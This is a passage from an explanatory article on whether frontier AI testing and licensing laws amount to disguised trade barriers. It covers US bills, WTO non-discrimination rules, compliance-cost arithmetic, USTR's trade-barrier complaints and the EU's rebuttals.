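# AI safety evaluation and licensing rules as trade barriers against foreign developers

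## What safety evaluation and licensing rules are, and when a rule discriminates

Safety evaluation and licensing rules are laws that require the developer of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model to test it or get official approval for it, before or after its public release. The rules usually apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which usually take very large amounts of computing power to train. Legislators defend the rules by pointing to the harm a few of these models might do, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

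Trade law is relevant because very few countries have frontier developers of their own. A government that writes a testing rule for frontier models is therefore often regulating foreign companies, and those companies or their home governments may object that the rule is a trade barrier presented as a safety measure.

### Disclosure, evaluation and licence

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report something, such as a safety plan or a notice of a serious incident. A safety evaluation rule requires a developer to have a model tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour by its own staff, an outside body or a government. A licensing rule prohibits a developer from developing, releasing or offering a model until an authority has approved or registered the model.

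Actual bills mix these. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, consists mostly of disclosure and evaluation. Frontier model developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill also includes licensing, but of the organisations that assess AI companies. A new under secretary of commerce would license them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

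That last power resembles a licence but works differently. Where the government can only suspend, a developer may release its model unless an official acts. Under a licence, the developer must wait for approval, so an authority can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. The difference is large for a foreign company, which has less access to the officials concerned.

A draft bill from the American developer Anthropic is at the permissive end. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test models and publish safety plans, and would provide for regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury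 to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further towards a licence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would have to enter a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer could not release the model without complying, and would face steep daily fines for ignoring the rule. On request, it would also have to hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. These requirements don't mention nationality, but only foreign developers, such as French or Chinese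 companies, would be giving their most valuable asset to another country's government.

### Where the frontier developers are

American institutions produced 50 of the notable AI models released in 2025, Chinese institutions 30, South Korean institutions 5 and European institutions 2, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The list of models comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose staff select them by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. The list is not exhaustive, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

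Computing power is a stricter measure. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. In mid-2025 it held 33 models: 26 from seven American companies, four from three Chinese companies, two from the French company Mistral and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many of the computing figures are estimates. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the computing power from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the researchers tested it on models with known figures. Mistral's two models are at 1.1 and 2.1 times the threshold, both marked as low-precision, so an error of that size could take Europe off the list, but the American lead is too wide for such errors to matter.

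Europe also builds models, but seldom at this scale. In Epoch AI's wider class of "large-scale" models, the EU has 45 and the United Kingdom 42. The United States has more than half of the total, and China has a quarter, a share that is rising. A report by the technology investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom names Mistral as the only European company with significant releases of large language models, according to The Decoder's summary, *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*. Prosus would gain from more investment in European technology and so has reason to exaggerate the gap, but Epoch AI's counts also show one.

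The gap will be slow to close, because the hardware is concentrated as well. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had counted 184 state-backed projects for national self-reliance in AI across 67 countries by mid-2026. Most of the model projects that disclose a starting point adapt foreign models, three-fifths of which are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About 40% of all the model projects start from scratch, but all of these lag far behind the frontier.

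For most countries, a rule on frontier models is in practice a rule on imports. Without one, a foreign government and a foreign company make all the decisions about systems that a country's own citizens use. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, complained of this after Anthropic cut off access to two of its models in June 2026 and later restored it. *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, an ITPro article, quotes a column in which Mensch wrote that "the decision wasn't taken in Europe, nor for Europeans". Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells a European alternative.

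Of the models for which Epoch AI's list gives a training compute figure, only two exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the US Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, and both are American. If the EU had passed the same bill, it would have looked aimed at American developers.

### Equal treatment, and three ways to fall short of it

International trade agreements, above all those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), require equal treatment in two ways. National treatment is the duty to treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no less favourably than like domestic ones. Most-favoured-nation treatment is the duty to treat all trading partners alike. A government that makes trade easier for one country must do the same for every WTO member, with exceptions for free trade areas, customs unions and tariff preferences for developing countries, according to *Basic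 principles of the WTO* by the Swiss economics ministry (SECO). Both duties are meant to ensure that no party to an agreement is "picked out and treated unfavourably on the grounds of their nationality", according to a WTO note, *Non-Discrimination* (2002).

The Hinrich Foundation (2017), which works on trade policy, asks whether Japanese shochu and Russian vodka are "like" products. Suppose they are, and that a country distils shochu but imports all its vodka. A tax on foreign spirits alone breaks the national treatment promise. A tax on Russian vodka that spares Polish vodka breaks the most-favoured-nation promise. In both cases, the discrimination is written into the law.

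Now suppose that the tax applies to all spirits and rises with their alcohol content. Vodka is usually stronger than shochu, so importers pay more, but the government can explain why: it wants people to drink less alcohol. If it taxes spirits that the distiller has filtered through charcoal, as vodka makers commonly do, importers again pay more, and this time nobody can say what the filter has to do with health. Both taxes are facially neutral, which means that their text makes no distinction by nationality. Only the charcoal tax is a case of de facto discrimination: worse treatment of foreign firms that arises from a neutral rule's effect and that the rule's purpose cannot justify. (How tribunals decide what a purpose can justify is a subject of its own, and the answer differs from treaty to treaty.)

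AI rules can discriminate in the same ways. Some would explicitly single out foreigners, for example by barring models from a listed country or requiring licences only from foreign developers. A law that exempts only one domestic firm also belongs in this group, because the exemption distinguishes by origin even if most domestic firms must comply.

A rule can also be neutral in wording but unequal in effect. A threshold set by computing power, revenue or number of users applies to any company that crosses it, and in most countries only foreign companies do. A government may choose a threshold because it is the best available guide to danger, as alcohol content is for drinks, or because the largest local company falls just under it. The wording and the companies covered can be the same in both cases, so a list of who has to comply does not show why the government chose the threshold.

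Discrimination is hardest to detect when officials apply a neutral rule unequally. The rule's text and threshold may both be fair, but an examiner might accept a domestic company's test results while repeating every test on a foreign model, or approve the domestic model in a month and keep the foreign one waiting for a year. Proof has to come from the examiner's own records of waiting times, document requests and refusals, which outsiders seldom see. Licences are the most exposed to this problem because they give officials the most discretion, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan gives them little.

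The legal duties cover more than open discrimination. For services, national treatment also covers rules that discriminate without mentioning origin, and *De facto Discrimination Under GATS National Treatment*, a journal article on the WTO's services agreement, notes that overt discrimination is relatively easy to identify. National treatment compares a foreign product or supplier with a like domestic one. This is rarely a problem in the drinks trade, but a country with no frontier AI developer may have nothing to compare. A complaint there would have to treat smaller local models as "like" the foreign ones, or rely on the most-favoured-nation duty and compare, say, the treatment of American developers with that of Chinese ones.

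### Two meanings of "discriminatory"

In politics, calling a rule discriminatory usually means that its burden falls on the speaker's own country's firms. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the EU law's cost because they supply most of the models it regulates. In July 2026, members of the US Congress made a similar argument about two other EU laws, which cover competition and content on large online platforms. They said the rules disproportionately hit Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, and urged President Trump to open an investigation under Section 301, which Washington has used to justify tariff threats. The European Commission has consistently rejected that description, according to *US lawmakers press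 Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission has also used the word, in a June 2026 warning to the United States about export controls on Anthropic (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Euronews, 2026). That dispute was about who may receive an American model rather than who may sell one in Europe, but the complaint of unequal treatment was the same, with the parties reversed.

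In the narrower legal sense, a rule discriminates only if its difference in treatment cannot be justified. A rule can pass that test even if foreigners bear its whole cost, and a rule that costs them very little can fail it, as a tiny tax on charcoal filtering would. So when an American official calls a European testing rule discriminatory and a European official denies it, both may be right, because the American may mean that foreigners pay more and the European that the rule is justified. Much of the quarrel over AI rules comes from this difference in meaning. Both sides quote market-share statistics, but these can settle only who pays, not whether the rule is justified.

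Some argue that safety rules can shut foreign developers out of a market even when they are worded neutrally, through their cost, their thresholds or the discretion they give officials. Others argue that an unequal burden is not discrimination if the rule is based on risk, because any rule will mostly affect foreigners in a market where most suppliers are foreign. A third group would deliberately treat some foreign developers differently on security grounds. Daniel Remler of CNAS, for example, calls advanced Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security".

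## The case that safety rules can shut out foreign developers

A government would find it hard to protect its AI companies from foreign competition with a tariff, because models reach customers over the internet without passing through a port. A testing or licensing rule could have the same effect, and the government could justify it on safety grounds. Even if a rule is sincerely meant, critics can argue that it costs foreign developers more than safety requires and that officials have little reason to prevent this.

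### Why costly rules find supporters

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, supplied half of the theory. A large company can drive out competitors by selling below cost, but it loses the most during the price war because it sells the most. Raising its rivals' production costs is cheaper. The rivals then sell less or charge more, the market price rises, and the large company gains at once, even if no rival closes.

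A large company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs. If the price rises by Δp and the company's average cost by Δc, it earns more on every unit it still sells whenever Δp > Δc. Suppose a rule adds $1 per subscription to the largest company's costs and $4 to its smaller rivals' costs, and raises the market price by $3. The largest company then makes $2 more per subscription. Salop and Scheffman gave mandatory product standards as an example of raising rivals' costs, since a standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that already meets it.

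Alan Sykes, a scholar of trade law, defined regulatory protectionism in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (1999) as a cost disadvantage that a regulation puts on foreign firms, either by discriminating against them or by burdening them in a way that no genuine regulatory aim requires. He thought it worse than a tariff because a $10 million tariff moves money from the importer to the treasury, which can spend it, while a pointless test that costs $10 million uses up staff time and computing that nobody gets back. Governments therefore have reason to ban regulatory protectionism even where they tolerate tariffs.

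Sykes's definition also requires a critic of an AI testing rule to identify a particular cost that falls on foreign developers and adds nothing to safety.

Rules can distort trade whether or not officials intend them to. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) describes officials who act under pressure from business leaders to limit foreign competitors' market power, and others who want domestic suppliers for the sake of local control. Aaronson also finds unintended distortions, such as those caused by India's and the EU's restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

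### Costs that repeat at every border

The simplest way a neutral rule can burden foreigners is through a fixed compliance cost, one that stays the same however much the company sells. A developer has to read the law, write the required documents, run the evaluations and pay lawyers. If ten countries each have their own rule, a developer that sells in all ten pays ten times for the same model. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon in one country can do so in the next, so the tenth set of tests will seldom find much that the first nine missed. (Some local testing does add something. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Korean.)

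A good part of this cost arises when authorities reject test results from the developer's home country and order the tests again. A refusal may be sensible, since an authority often can't tell whether a foreign laboratory is competent or independent. But it makes a developer's access to the market depend on relations between two governments. EU privacy law offers a precedent, since it lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the EU has judged adequate. Each judgement requires a proposal from the European Commission, an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the approval of the member states' representatives and a formal adoption. By 2024 the EU had recognised only fifteen countries, according to Aaronson. A company from any other country could not get the same treatment by protecting data well itself.

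Some rules also require a local representative or office. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a working example. According to the US International Trade Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, a foreign AI company may have to appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of these marks:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
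- an average of one million domestic users a day over three months

A foreign company may also have to appoint a representative in Korea if it has been fined for defying an order from the science ministry. The AI revenue threshold is low. If a representative cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), a company just above the threshold would spend 4.5% of its AI revenue on the appointment, while the expense would be negligible for a company the size of Google. Korean companies don't need a representative because the ministry can already reach them. Supporters can defend the rule on the same grounds, because a ministry cannot easily enforce an order against a company with no address in the country. Although the duty applies only to foreign companies, it would be hard to show that the spending serves no purpose.

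### Handing over the model

Inspection of a model's weights or source code imposes a different kind of burden, the risk of a leak, which has little to do with the expense of complying. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, and can usually adapt it, without paying for the training. A developer that gives them to a foreign ministry risks having an official, a contractor or a hacker pass them to a local competitor. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would expose foreign developers to this risk by requiring them to provide weights on request.

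Even if nothing leaks, a cautious developer may decide that the market isn't worth the risk and stay away, leaving it to domestic companies. This kind of suspicion has a history in trade with China, where, according to Aaronson, the government has used forced technology transfer, subsidies and venture funds to build up its AI industry.

A bigger compliance budget does least to answer the critics' objection to giving examiners access to model weights. But the safety aim may require that access. Some evaluations, such as checking how easily someone could retrain a model to remove its safeguards, work best with direct access to the weights. The dispute therefore tends to come down to where the inspection happens and who sees the results. An examiner who works on the developer's own computers learns nearly as much without taking the weights away.

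### Tests that suit local products

A government can also write a test to fit what its own companies make. For centuries, German law reserved the name "Bier" for drinks made from malt, hops, yeast and water, the ingredients German brewers already used. Foreign brewers who used rice or maize had to change their recipe or their label, until the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 1987.

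An AI rule could have a similar effect without much malice. Suppose it requires every developer to monitor how people use its model and to cut off anyone who misuses it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download can't, because users run the model on their own machines. Mistral and many Chinese developers publish weights, while the leading American companies mostly don't, so an American law with this requirement would burden foreign developers much more. There is a plausible safety reason to treat the two kinds of release differently, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Such a rule could arise without any lobbying by domestic firms, simply because the officials who drafted it considered only domestic products.

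Certification rules raise the same worry. In 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative objected that South Korea was deliberately keeping American companies out of its security certification system and its purchases of AI infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026).

### Thresholds between home and foreign firms

Critics complain most about thresholds, and most of their examples come from competition and media law. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026), in *Comments of ITIF*, a filing to USTR from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, propose the term "non-tariff attacks" for rules that look neutral but whose thresholds, scope and enforcement fall almost entirely on American firms. One of their examples is Brazil's Digital Markets Bill, under which regulators could designate only companies with revenue above 5 billion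 reais (about $900 million) in Brazil or 50 billion reais worldwide. The Brazilian government expects this to cover five to ten companies, and Balbontin and Nagrath say that most would be American and none Brazilian.

Canada's broadcasting regulator required streaming services to help pay for Canadian content if they earned at least 25 million Canadian dollars in the country and had no affiliation with a Canadian broadcaster. The affiliation test comes close to naming foreign companies explicitly. But Canadian broadcasters had obligations too. In May 2026, the regulator raised the streamers' share from 5% to 15% of Canadian revenue and set the broadcasters' share at 25%. Balbontin and Nagrath reply that broadcasters can mostly meet their obligations with programmes they already make. The next month, largely under American pressure, the government told the regulator to review the decision.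 It later promised to replace the original 5% with federal money.

Neither law is about safety, which weakens them as evidence about safety rules. A revenue threshold suits a competition law, which targets market power, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a company with few customers can train a very capable one. An AI law that used revenue alone to decide whose models need testing would therefore be easier to attack than Brazil's bill. Computing power would be a better guide to danger.

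### Discretion and delay

Vague terms favor companies that can easily ask regulators what they mean. In 2023 the Chinese government announced new restrictions on exports of "important" data without clearly defining the term. EU officials complained that the confusion could lead companies to disinvest. A revision in March 2024 exempted data from activities such as international trade if it contained no personal information or "important data", but some foreign firms said they still did not understand the term, as Aaronson recounts.

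The law firm King & Spalding warns non-EU technology providers that compliance duties tend to expand when policy documents treat foreign technology as a governance risk in itself. This is a forecast, since the firm describes the burdens of the EU's AI Act as untested. The firm also sells compliance advice.

Approval delays do the most damage where models become outdated within months. Suppose a new model's potential sales halve every four months as competitors catch up, whether or not it is on the market. A developer that waits *d* months for approval then keeps 2^(−d/4) of the revenue it would have earned with an immediate release. (The formula ignores customers who postpone purchases until the release.) A domestic developer approved in one month loses about 16%. A foreign developer approved in four months loses half, and one approved in a year loses seven-eighths. These losses occur even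 if the authority refuses no application and can justify each week of review. A four-month delay would matter far less for a car or a medicine, which sells for years.

### Fines on worldwide turnover

Many technology laws cap fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue. Under a hypothetical 4% cap, a domestic company with $1 billion in revenue, all from its home country, risks a fine of $40 million, or about two weeks of revenue. A foreign company with the same revenue in that country but $50 billion worldwide risks $2 billion, or two years of its local revenue. If its local profit is $250 million a year, the foreign company would do better to leave once it thinks the yearly chance of a maximum fine is above one in eight. A domestic company with the same profit would still make money even if it were fined the maximum every year.

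Governments base fines on turnover because a company with $50 billion in revenue could treat a $40 million penalty as a fee for breaking the law. A company that complies pays no fine. The threat pushes out honest firms only when they cannot tell in advance whether they comply, so turnover fines do the most harm when the rules are vague.

Balbontin and Nagrath count $21.7 billion in fines that foreign governments imposed on American technology companies from 2018 to July 2026, and argue that fines tied to worldwide turnover burden American firms disproportionately. Their database covers only American companies, so the total cannot show that others paid less for similar conduct. They do compare American and Korean firms penalized by South Korea's competition authority, and find that the American firms paid on average 21 times as much between 2016 and 2025. Much of that gap could come from differences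 in company size.

Large fines also raise suspicions about regulators' motives. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion column hostile to EU regulation, quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' payments into the EU budget. A minister's welcoming the money doesn't show that the officials who set the fine were after it, but it gives a foreign company some reason to wonder whether they were.

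### A worked example, and where it fails

Suppose, using invented figures, a country's evaluation rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and each developer keeps 25% of its local revenue before paying that cost.

| Developer | Local revenue | Cost of the rule | Cost as share of local revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% |
| Small entrant | $40 million | $20 million | 50% |

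Suppose a safety rule imposes a fixed cost of $20 million on each developer, and each keeps 25% of its local revenue before paying that cost. An incumbent that keeps $250 million can easily pay, but an entrant that keeps $10 million can't. A developer needs local revenue of F/m to break even, where F is the fixed cost and m is the share of revenue it keeps. Here that is $20 million divided by 0.25, or $80 million. The same rule therefore keeps out more developers in smaller markets. If a country's customers spend $200 million a year on AI models, each developer needs 40% of the market to cover the cost, so at most two can break even. If they spend $2 billion, each needs only 4%.

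In most industries this arithmetic favours domestic firms. Companies usually sell most in their home market, so the incumbent in the table tends to be local and the entrant foreign. A rule with a high fixed cost then has the effect the critics describe. The effect is strongest when the rule also requires repeat testing, because a foreign entrant has already paid for one round of tests at home.

In frontier AI the positions are mostly reversed. The large incumbent in a European or Brazilian market is likely to be American, and the small entrant is as likely to be a local start-up as a foreign one. The rule costs the American company 2% of its revenue and the start-up half of its revenue. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, the foreign giant gains from the rule and might sensibly lobby for it. Such a rule would be a very bad way for a government to protect its start-ups.

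Estimates from critics of EU law support the same conclusion. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, told USTR that the AI Act and several other EU laws each impose, or are likely to impose, direct compliance costs of more than $100 million a year on major American technology firms. Even if one company with annual revenue of $100 billion paid the whole $100 million, that would be a thousandth of its revenue. ICLE adds that the indirect costs, such as delayed launches and abandoned products, are much larger. That may be right, but the complaint is then about delay and uncertainty rather than the fixed cost.

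A government can protect its start-ups by exempting every developer with local revenue below, say, $100 million. Only the American company then pays, which revives the accusation of targeting, but 2% of revenue still doesn't drive it away. Fixed compliance costs won't shut out a very large company, but a demand for its model weights, a long wait for approval or a fine scaled to its worldwide turnover might.

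Fixed costs weigh most on foreign developers that trail the market leaders. Mistral in South Korea or a Korean laboratory in Brazil would be in the position of the entrant in the table, with modest local sales and a separate test to pay for in each new country. Their complaints get less attention than those of the American companies, which have the US government's support.

### Who makes the complaint

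The American government complains the loudest, mainly through the National Trade Estimate, an annual report to the president and Congress on foreign trade barriers. The latest edition, which USTR (2026) submitted on 31 March, covers 63 trading partners and draws heavily on submissions from business, of which USTR posted 167, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) submitted a list of 516 enacted and proposed digital barriers in 61 countries. The Consumer Technology Association asked USTR to address measures on artificial intelligence among the barriers.

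USTR listed the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier, as it had in 2025, and added AI-related policies in five other jurisdictions. The count comes from *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* by St. Louis (2026), a critic who directs the trade programme at the consumer group Public Citizen and accuses USTR of repeating the demands of large technology companies. St. Louis says that in the new entries USTR largely opposes attempts to develop local AI industries. The entries include Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and computing infrastructure, and government purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador.

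The Korean entry shows how much these complaints differ from a dispute over safety. In May 2025 the science ministry allowed only Korean companies to bid to supply the government with advanced AI chips and cloud services. A ministry official later defended the decision by citing special circumstances, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026). The decision openly favored domestic suppliers in public purchasing. Of the AI policies that St. Louis describes, only the AI Act is a safety rule.

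An entry in the report is also weak evidence that a measure discriminates. JETRO notes that the Biden administration's 2024 edition dropped many long-standing objections to digital trade barriers, and that the Trump administration restored much of the list a year later, after the presidential election. The 2026 edition adds statements on value added taxes in 56 economies, although importers and domestic sellers pay these taxes alike and USTR appears undecided on why they would be discriminatory. The report is a good guide to what American companies dislike and what their government will raise in negotiations.

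As of December 2023, Canada and the EU, which Aaronson calls significant exporters of AI, had reported no foreign barriers to data or AI, while the United States had already warned that AI regulation could distort trade. This is roughly what one would expect if countries with larger market shares complain more.

### Section 301 and EU technology rules

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows USTR to investigate a trading partner and impose tariffs if it finds that the partner's practices unfairly burden or restrict American commerce. USTR may act on practices it considers unreasonable as well as those it finds discriminatory, so a rule that treats every company alike can still lead to tariffs. USTR both conducts the investigation and decides the outcome, though the tariffs can be challenged in court.

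US threats against EU digital rules built up over a year. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with "digital taxes, legislation or regulations", according to *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI testing rule. In December USTR denounced what it called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service providers, and named European companies with wide access to the American market. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that Mistral was among them. Retaliation over European rules could therefore hit the only European developer near the frontier. The Commission replied that it applies its rules fairly and without discrimination.

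On 24 July 2026 Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation of the EU over billions of dollars in fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026; Engadget, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). He was responding to an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The European Commission had found that Google used its search engine to favour its own travel and shopping tools and stopped app developers from advertising other ways to pay.

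Four months later, USTR had apparently not opened an investigation of the EU's digital rules. A formal case begins with a published notice. On 11 March 2026, for example, USTR opened investigations of the EU and 15 other economies over excess manufacturing capacity. *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) reports that USTR then received 1,070 comments, heard nearly 140 witnesses and proposed a 15% tariff on the EU, with hearings on the proposal due in January 2027. Nothing similar has surfaced for the digital rules, and USTR's press releases of 2 to 18 November announced no such case. In their filing of 29 October, Balbontin and Nagrath were still recommending an investigation if negotiations failed, and on 28 November Townhall's columnist was still urging Trump to formally open one.

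No version of the plan targeted the AI Act. Trump objected to the fines. The members of Congress who wrote to him days earlier named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) also focuses on the Digital Markets Act. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had confirmed talks with the Commission in April about that law. To cover the AI Act, USTR would have to draft a wider notice than anyone has proposed, and it would have no AI Act fine on Google or Apple to cite.

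## The case that an unequal burden is not discrimination

Regulators and consumer advocates seldom dispute that foreign companies pay most of the cost of many technology rules, but they deny that this proves discrimination. Belgium grows no bananas, so a Belgian limit on pesticide residues in bananas costs only foreign growers money, yet it is not seen as protectionist because there are no Belgian growers to protect. On this view, a Belgian testing rule for frontier models is the same kind of measure.

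### Why the burden follows the supply

A safety rule has to apply to whoever supplies the risky product, because the supplier is usually the one who can test it and fix it. Suppose six companies sell frontier models in a country, five of them foreign, and a testing rule costs each of them $20 million a year. The foreign companies pay $100 million of the $120 million, or 83%. If the test cost $1 million instead, they would still pay 83%. The share depends only on who is in the market, so it is the same for a useful test and a useless one. In a country with no frontier developer of its own, foreign companies pay 100% under any rule.

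If a high foreign share of the burden proved discrimination, a government could comply only by dropping the rule or by testing local companies whose models don't pose the risk. The United States could pass the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because American developers would bear much of its cost, but Belgium could not pass the same text. It would be absurd for countries that import a dangerous product to have less right to protect their citizens from it than the countries that make it.

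The Trade Justice Education Fund's *Big Tech's "Digital Trade" Trojan Horse Strategy* criticises trade clauses that forbid digital policies with a "discriminatory effect", because they can prohibit a neutral law that burdens dominant firms more than others. Its example is a South Korean law against anti-competitive practices in app stores, which Apple and Google urged American trade officials to attack as discriminatory because it affected them more than other businesses. The Disruptive Competition Project, an industry blog, replies that such critics are attacking national treatment itself, which WTO members and every later American trade agreement have adopted. But a government can accept national treatment and still object to a clause that treats a larger effect on the market leader as a violation.

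The argument from supply rebuts only complaints that rely on market share alone, not those that meet Sykes's definition of regulatory protectionism.

### What trade agreements leave to governments

Trade agreements also reserve a right to regulate. In the preamble to the WTO's agreement on services (GATS), members recognised each other's right to regulate services to pursue national policy objectives. In the preamble to the agreement on technical rules for goods (the TBT Agreement), they accepted that each country may protect health and safety at the level it considers appropriate, so long as it does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade. Lester (2021), a trade scholar at the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, adds that the agreements contain exceptions for laws with public policy aims, even where those laws breach an obligation. Lester describes a long argument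 in trade law over how to judge whether a government intended to discriminate and whether its law had that effect.

Some legal scholars go further and invoke the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a grave threat before the science is settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes two versions. The stronger one requires AI developers to show that their products are safe, because they hold most of the information about the danger. Under the weaker one, a government is justified in imposing restrictions but not obliged to. The article cites the WTO's 2001 asbestos ruling, in which Canada, an exporter, failed to overturn a French ban. The judges accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy, which would help a government that sides with the more worried AI researchers. However, asbestos had been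 killing people for decades, while the worst harms that AI testing rules are meant to prevent have not happened, so a tribunal would have less evidence.

Consumer advocates trust these safeguards less. Bot Populi, a site that publishes civil-society writing on technology, argues that the exceptions in a draft WTO agreement on electronic commerce are too narrow for AI, and that any ban on requiring companies to disclose source code would make them harder to hold accountable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that governments have used trade disputes to defeat other countries' environmental and health rules.

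### The Commission's and Public Citizen's replies

The European Commission's standard answer to Washington is that its rules apply regardless of nationality. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in December 2025 that they "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", according to Fortune (2025). The fullest version of this argument is in a letter about the Digital Markets Act that two of the Commission's vice-presidents, Teresa Ribera and Henna Virkkunen, sent to the US Congress in March 2025. They wrote that a company becomes a "gatekeeper", with special duties, by crossing numerical thresholds that "do not allow the Commission to discriminate" by headquarters. As evidence, they noted that one of the seven gatekeepers is based in the EU and one in China, according to *Commission defends EU digital markets rules in the face of US attacks* (Corlin, 2025).

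The one European gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act is Booking.com, which is Dutch but belongs to the American company Booking Holdings. This ownership weakens the Commission's best example of a European company covered by the law. It also explains why ITIF counts five American gatekeepers, while a brief for the Italian institute IAI counts six.

According to the Deccan Herald, a spokesperson made a similar point about the Digital Services Act in August 2025, noting that the last three enforcement decisions were against AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all Chinese-owned. This counters the charge that Brussels singles out Americans, but not the broader charge that it singles out foreigners. The same is true of the first information requests under the AI Act, which the Commission sent to more than 30 AI providers around the start of September 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي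 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received them too, but the Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether comparable European developers received the same questions.

Another Commission spokesperson, Paula Pinho, called regulating economic activity on EU territory a "sovereign right", according to National Technology News' *EU rejects tariff threat as Trump attacks digital services rules*. The 2024 edition of USTR's trade-barrier report had used the same phrase, recognising that countries have "a sovereign right to adopt measures in furtherance of legitimate public purposes". Public Citizen quoted that line in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* (2025) and asked USTR to return to it. The group wanted the 2026 edition to cover actual trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas and import licences, and to leave out public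 interest laws, "especially those that treat domestic and foreign goods, firms, and services alike". It named the AI Act among the laws to remove.

USTR kept the AI Act in the 2026 edition. St. Louis answers that countries should be free to protect consumers' safety without facing challenges made purely for corporate profit. Public Citizen also warns that such a list helps companies fight similar laws at home. An American developer that had persuaded USTR to call European safety evaluations a barrier could quote USTR if Congress proposed its own.

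However, Public Citizen's principle doesn't cover every law it defends. The laws it wants off the list include existing or proposed limits on the use of foreign cloud services, which treat foreign and domestic providers differently. There may be good reasons for some of these limits, but equal treatment can't be the justification.

### Thresholds that spare home firms

Equal wording can hide a number chosen to exempt local companies. ITIF makes this case against the Digital Markets Act, under which a company qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has:

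- EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for one of its main services

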